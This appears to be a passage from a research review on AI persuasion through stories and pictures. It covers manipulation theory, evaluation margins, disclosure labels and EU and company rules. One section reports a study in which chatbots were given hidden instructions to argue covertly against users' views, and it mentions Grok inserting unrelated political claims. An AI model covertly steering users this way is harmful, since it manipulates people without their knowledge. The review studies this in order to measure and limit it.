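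The errors depended on the form of the reply. Replies that relied only on emotion had persuaded 42 per cent of the people who received them, but persuaded the models just 24 per cent of the time on average. The human figure is rough because it is based on only about 60 replies. If it is right, a simulated experiment would underestimate how persuasive emotional appeals are. All eight models also became harder to persuade when they were told to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers.

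In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's background, personality and first opinion. Five of the six showed no consistent bias in the average final opinion. But the simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones did, and by less each time. Most models also produced too many neutral answers. When the models had to predict the first opinions too, all six failed to match participants' final opinions.

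The models' rankings of the comments by convincingness had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings (between −.04 and .02). The participants also disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched them closely. The simulation's response to wording is more worrying. Half of the participants saw each topic as a statement in favour, and half as a statement against. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the participants, support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points on a five-point scale with the statement in favour, and by 0.05 with the statement against. Among real participants, the falls were 0.43 and 0.36, a difference that chance could explain. Researchers who relied on the simulation would have reported an effect of form that people don't show.

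Simulated people may also respond to messages that contain no argument. Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a crude persuader that only repeated that a proposition was true, or that it was false. The crude persuader moved ordinary simulated participants more than GPT-5 did. In a conversation about internet censorship, it moved one participant by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments moved the same participant by less than 0.01. The crude persuader ranked second among six persuaders, which included several leading models.

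Models can still help researchers prepare an experiment, for example by flagging a leaflet that leaves out one of the claims. But when models stand in for participants, even a better simulation can build the result into the measurement. Moore and colleagues also built a simulated participant that keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them by explicit rules. The crude persuader shifted its beliefs less than GPT-5 did, and an LLM judge rated its conversations about as humanlike as real ones. But the researchers had decided in advance whether each simulated person would respond to logic, emotion or authority, so an experiment that used it to compare a story with a list of facts would largely reproduce those assumptions.

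## Setting limits on non-argument influence

Stories, pictures and metaphors can mislead people, but they can also help people grasp what numbers leave abstract, so evidence that a story persuades better than a plain statement of the same claims doesn't settle whether anyone should limit it. Anyone who sets a limit has to decide what makes influence wrong, then find a measurable sign of it. Companies and the European Union have written rules about manipulation, but most of them concern serious harm or large-scale effects, and few would apply to one honest story. Warnings that an AI may be trying to persuade people reduce its influence, but they seem to weaken factual arguments too.

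### When influence is wrong

Many philosophers object to influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that manipulation, by which they mean hidden influence, exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. People who discover it feel "played" because they acted for reasons they didn't recognize. Someone who knows about an influence can take it into account, so Susser and colleagues regard an obvious guilt trip as a failed attempt at manipulation.

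In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) proposed a broader test, under which influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He thought manipulation often worked through associations and vivid description, and one of his test cases was an advertisement in which an attractive couple step out of a new car on their way to a party. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he called manipulation "a form of trickery that fails to treat people with respect". To illustrate, he told the interviewer how sad and dispirited he would be if people disliked his book. His tactic was obvious, so it wasn't successful manipulation under the hidden-influence definition.

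Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, focuses on the mental state that influence leaves someone in. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to put someone in a "faulty mental state" that falls short of these ideals. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to nagging and peer pressure, which he thinks work by getting people to act against their better judgement.

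Other philosophers deny that feeling and imagination bypass reasoning. Martha Nussbaum has argued that novels teach people to imagine lives unlike their own, and that good public decisions require this ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people apply the Golden Rule by imagining being on the receiving end of their own actions, and few would call that manipulative. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking needn't be manipulative either, even if smokers learn nothing new from them. If some emotional appeals count as good reasoning, we still need a way to tell which ones.

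### One story about two operations

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient this true story: "Ruth's pain went within a month. But the operation had damaged a nerve, and she can't feel her right foot. She has sold her car."

Now suppose the patient is considering one of two operations. The riskier one damages a nerve in 1 patient in 20, and the safer one in 1 patient in 20,000. Before reading about Ruth, patients guess that the risk is 1 in 200, and afterwards they guess 1 in 50. The story has brought their guess closer to the truth for the riskier operation, but for the safer one it has taken the guess from 100 times too high to 400 times too high.

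The words are the same in both cases, and patients may think about them in the same way. A test based only on whether the influence was hidden, or on how much people reflected, will therefore produce the same result for both stories. Noggle's account distinguishes them, because only the story about the safer operation leaves patients with a worse belief and probably more fear than the risk justifies.

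The view that stories improve understanding is also partly right in both cases. Ruth's story shows what losing the feeling in a foot does to someone's life, which the phrase "nerve damage" doesn't convey. Like a picture of a harm, it shows how bad the complication is but not how common. A chatbot that adds the complication's true rate can keep the benefit of the story and remove much of the exaggeration.

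Some philosophers judge manipulation by what the influencer believes, and others by whether the resulting belief or emotion is faulty. The second standard is easier to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has to establish what the chatbot believes about nerve damage. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests a different criterion, that a manipulator is indifferent to whether the method of influence reveals good reasons to the other person. A chatbot trained only to get patients to cancel operations would meet this criterion even if Ruth's story were representative.

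Klenk also asks whether hidden influence must conceal its aim, its psychological mechanism or its source. If concealing the source is enough, every unlabelled AI text is manipulative, even a weather report. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects to a further step in Susser and colleagues' argument. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics who say that a technology reduces people's autonomy need to show this empirically.

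Ruth's case is unusually easy because evaluators can compare people's beliefs with the true risk. Nobody can look up how worried a resident should be about eleven injuries on Mill Road in five years. For such questions, evaluators have to limit something they can measure, and any limit will restrict some stories that improve people's judgement.

### What to measure

Evaluators could limit propensity, for example by requiring that no more than 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers to medical questions contain a story the user didn't ask for. A developer can check this before release without recruiting participants. But the limit would treat Ruth's story the same for both operations, and DeepMind found that more manipulative cues did not reliably increase persuasion. A propensity limit makes most sense for tactics that are objectionable even when they fail, such as inventing a deadline. Akbulut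 and colleagues call the wrong done by such attempts "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", which depends on whether the person ends up worse off.

A limit on the form effect would restrict how much more a chatbot could persuade people by putting its claims in a story or beside a picture, but not how much it could persuade them by stating those claims. This is the most direct limit on non-propositional persuasion, but also the hardest to test, because researchers need versions of a message that match in content. It would not stop a chatbot from persuading people with made-up statistics.

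Neither limit depends on how many people a system reaches. If a chatbot's stories add 0.8 points to support for a policy among people who read them, but only 3 per cent of its users do, average support among all users rises by 0.024 points. A picture that adds only 0.1 points but appears in every user's feed raises the average by about four times as much. A limit on total influence would therefore suit elections, but it would not protect a patient who is persuaded to cancel an operation she needs, because one person barely changes an average.

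### Upper bounds and margins

To show that a system is within a limit, evaluators need to show that the effect is probably below a margin they chose in advance. A non-significant result isn't enough to show this.

Suppose that the margin is 2 points on a 100-point opinion scale. A matched-content experiment estimates that stories have a form effect of 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.6. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is:

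upper bound = estimate + 1.645 × standard error = 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.6 ≈ 1.8

The upper bound of 1.8 is below the limit of 2, so the system passes. With a standard error of 1.2, the same estimate would have an upper bound of 2.8, and the system would fail. The estimate doesn't differ significantly from zero in either case, so an ordinary significance test would give the same result for both.

If opinions have a standard deviation of 20, a standard error of 0.6 requires about 2,200 people in each group. Adjusting for earlier opinions that correlate at .8 with the final ones would reduce this to about 800.

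Evaluators have to fix the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose a margin of 2 points because the bound turned out to be 1.8. They also need to count every attempt. With a margin of 2 points, a system with a true effect of exactly 2 points has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If its developer runs the experiment five times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 23 per cent.

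Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, chose 3.7 points, or d = 0.15, to test whether an AI label made any practical difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness. That margin would be too wide for stories, because the average advantage of stories over factual health messages is about d = 0.13. A system with that full advantage could still pass if the experiment were large enough. On the same scale, a margin of 2 points is about d = 0.08.

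A passing result can also hide large effects on a few people. An average of 0.8 points could mean that nine people in ten didn't change their minds and the tenth moved by 8 points. If the researchers suspected that one-tenth of participants were especially susceptible and analyzed them separately, the standard error for that group would be about 1.9, too large for a useful bound, so they would have to recruit many more people like them.

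The result applies only to the stories and instructions the researchers tested. A campaigner could write a better prompt, generate hundreds of stories and keep the ones that work, or train the model further on readers' responses. Evaluators can partly deal with this by testing the most persuasive version they can produce. They would still need separate experiments for pictures, voice and video, and for people who use the system every day.

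### Eight weeks of undisclosed persuasion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company that wanted to influence its users could be much more discreet. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work.

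The researchers built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The instruction limited the argument to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued overtly against their view.

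Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval about 0 to 0.07), while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour. By that measure, the hidden persuasion shifted 1 per cent of votes and the overt conversation shifted 21 per cent.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers deliberately chose a topic related to jobs and money and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested questions to the platform to create more openings.

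But the rarity of the arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received the arguments, the estimate only doubled, to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The mentions of basic income were probably too brief to persuade people. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

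Secrecy alone doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave some participants' chatbots a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably, and paid participants to discuss that subject. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later.

These results show how much passing a limit depends on what the limit covers. The upper bound for the hidden persuasion is about 0.06 standard deviations, or 1.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, which would fall within a 2-point margin. The overt conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on the same scale, which would far exceed that margin. Whether a regulator approved a chatbot that argues about basic income could depend on whether the limit applied to one conversation or to eight weeks of ordinary use.

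The experiment tested short arguments, so it provides no direct evidence about stories or pictures. A story is longer than a passing remark and might be harder to fit in, but a picture in a social media feed doesn't depend on a user raising the subject. Commercial influence may also be easier, because a company that wanted to promote a laptop, as in Camargo's example, could do so whenever someone asked which one to buy.

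Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users. The instruction was also deliberately restrained. A pushier chatbot might persuade more, but it would be easier to notice. Even the restrained chatbot made users slightly more likely to think the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to recommend it to a friend.

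### Existing rules

None of the main company and EU rules sets a numerical limit on how much extra persuasion a story or picture may add. Only some of them could apply to a story or picture that contains no false claim.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. It is built around "Critical Capability Levels", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level for manipulation covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". True stories and honest pictures could count towards this level because it concerns what a model can do to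 people's beliefs, though a single leaflet could not reach it.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and says DeepMind will extend its research to audio, video and images. She contrasts harmful manipulation, which exploits vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices, with beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence. Ruth's story about the riskier operation fits neither description well, because it helps patients by making them feel how serious a real risk is.

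OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023. It dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version and said it would handle it in other ways, including its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. A restriction on campaigning applies whether or not a message is true and whatever form it takes, so it could cover the injury figures as well as the story about Joan Doyle and the picture of the glove.

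In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, OpenAI told models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, one of which is human agency and another honesty and transparency. Such principles could apply to a chatbot that kept choosing true but unrepresentative stories, though they leave a lot to judgement.

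Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses honest stories more directly. It allows Claude to make emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. By that standard, Claude could tell Ruth's story to a patient considering the riskier operation. If the patient were considering the safer one, Claude would at least have to make clear how rare her injury is. But this rule covers only Claude's own attempts to convince people. When a campaign group asks for a persuasive leaflet, Claude isn't sincerely asserting what the leaflet says, so the constitution's guidance on avoiding harm applies instead.

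Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. A manipulative technique needn't involve a false claim, so a story or picture could qualify. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Their examples of potentially manipulative techniques include background sounds or images that alter someone's mood.

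The main obstacle is that Article 5 applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues note. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explains that manipulation is generally a legal wrong only when some harm beyond a social wrong is proved. Much everyday manipulation, such as promising children a reward for eating their vegetables, is legal. A chatbot that used true stories about rare injuries to frighten patients out of essential surgery might break the law, but the Mill Road leaflets almost certainly wouldn't.

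Companies that make general-purpose AI models can voluntarily sign the EU Code of Practice. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. This includes persuasion, deception and personalized targeting that distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. True stories and pictures could therefore count, but only as part of influence on that scale.

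Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025) warns that a general legal right not to be manipulated could be vague and overbroad. It recommends starting with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that cost people money. A regulator can recognize these practices without setting limits on the emotional effect of stories.

### Labels, warnings and restatements

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. This may be worthwhile for honesty's sake, but it doesn't seem to make AI arguments less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI wrote it, some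 saw a label saying that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92 per cent of people believed them.

Hedrih (2026) points out in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the data came from 2024 and the messages were deliberately factual and logical. A reader can assess such an argument without knowing who wrote it. A label might matter more for a story that readers take as testimony or a picture they take as a photograph. AI labels made fiction less absorbing, and warnings weakened the effect of deepfakes without removing it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels had only limited effects beyond perceived accuracy.

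Telling people what an AI is trying to do reduces its influence more than just labelling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Opinions in that group moved by only 6.3 points. The plain label probably made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers can't tell which part of the longer disclosure mattered, and participants may have reacted mainly to the order to conceal the chatbot's aim.

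A general warning can have a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by about 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60). Also telling people which side the model would argue for didn't detectably reduce the change further. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in generative AI.

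In the first experiment, the researchers randomly instructed the model to use either facts or emotional appeals. They found no sign that the warning's effect varied by strategy or topic, but small differences would have been hard to detect. Warnings also failed to reduce the biased writing assistant's influence in the Cornell experiments. It may be easier to remember that a chatbot is arguing for one side than to watch for bias when accepting a suggested sentence ending, because a writer may be thinking mainly about her essay.

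Halving persuasion isn't always an improvement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was told to use facts and evidence, but their disclosure still reduced its effect. A patient considering the riskier operation would be worse off if a warning led her to dismiss Ruth's story. Orchinik and Rand themselves call for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything.

More specific help might do that. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that points out a language model's manipulative tactics to its users. A chatbot could also restate a story's point literally. After Ruth's story, it could add: "This is one patient's experience. About 1 in 20,000 people who have this operation suffer nerve damage." A patient would then have a claim she could check and the figure missing from the story.

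A restatement could also backfire. Spelling out what a metaphor implies may make the point clearer, and repetition can make it seem truer. A statistic also may not calm someone who keeps picturing Ruth's foot. Researchers could test the restatement by showing patients the story with and without it, for both operations, and comparing their risk estimates with the true risks. If the restatement works, estimates should fall for the safer operation and rise for the riskier one.
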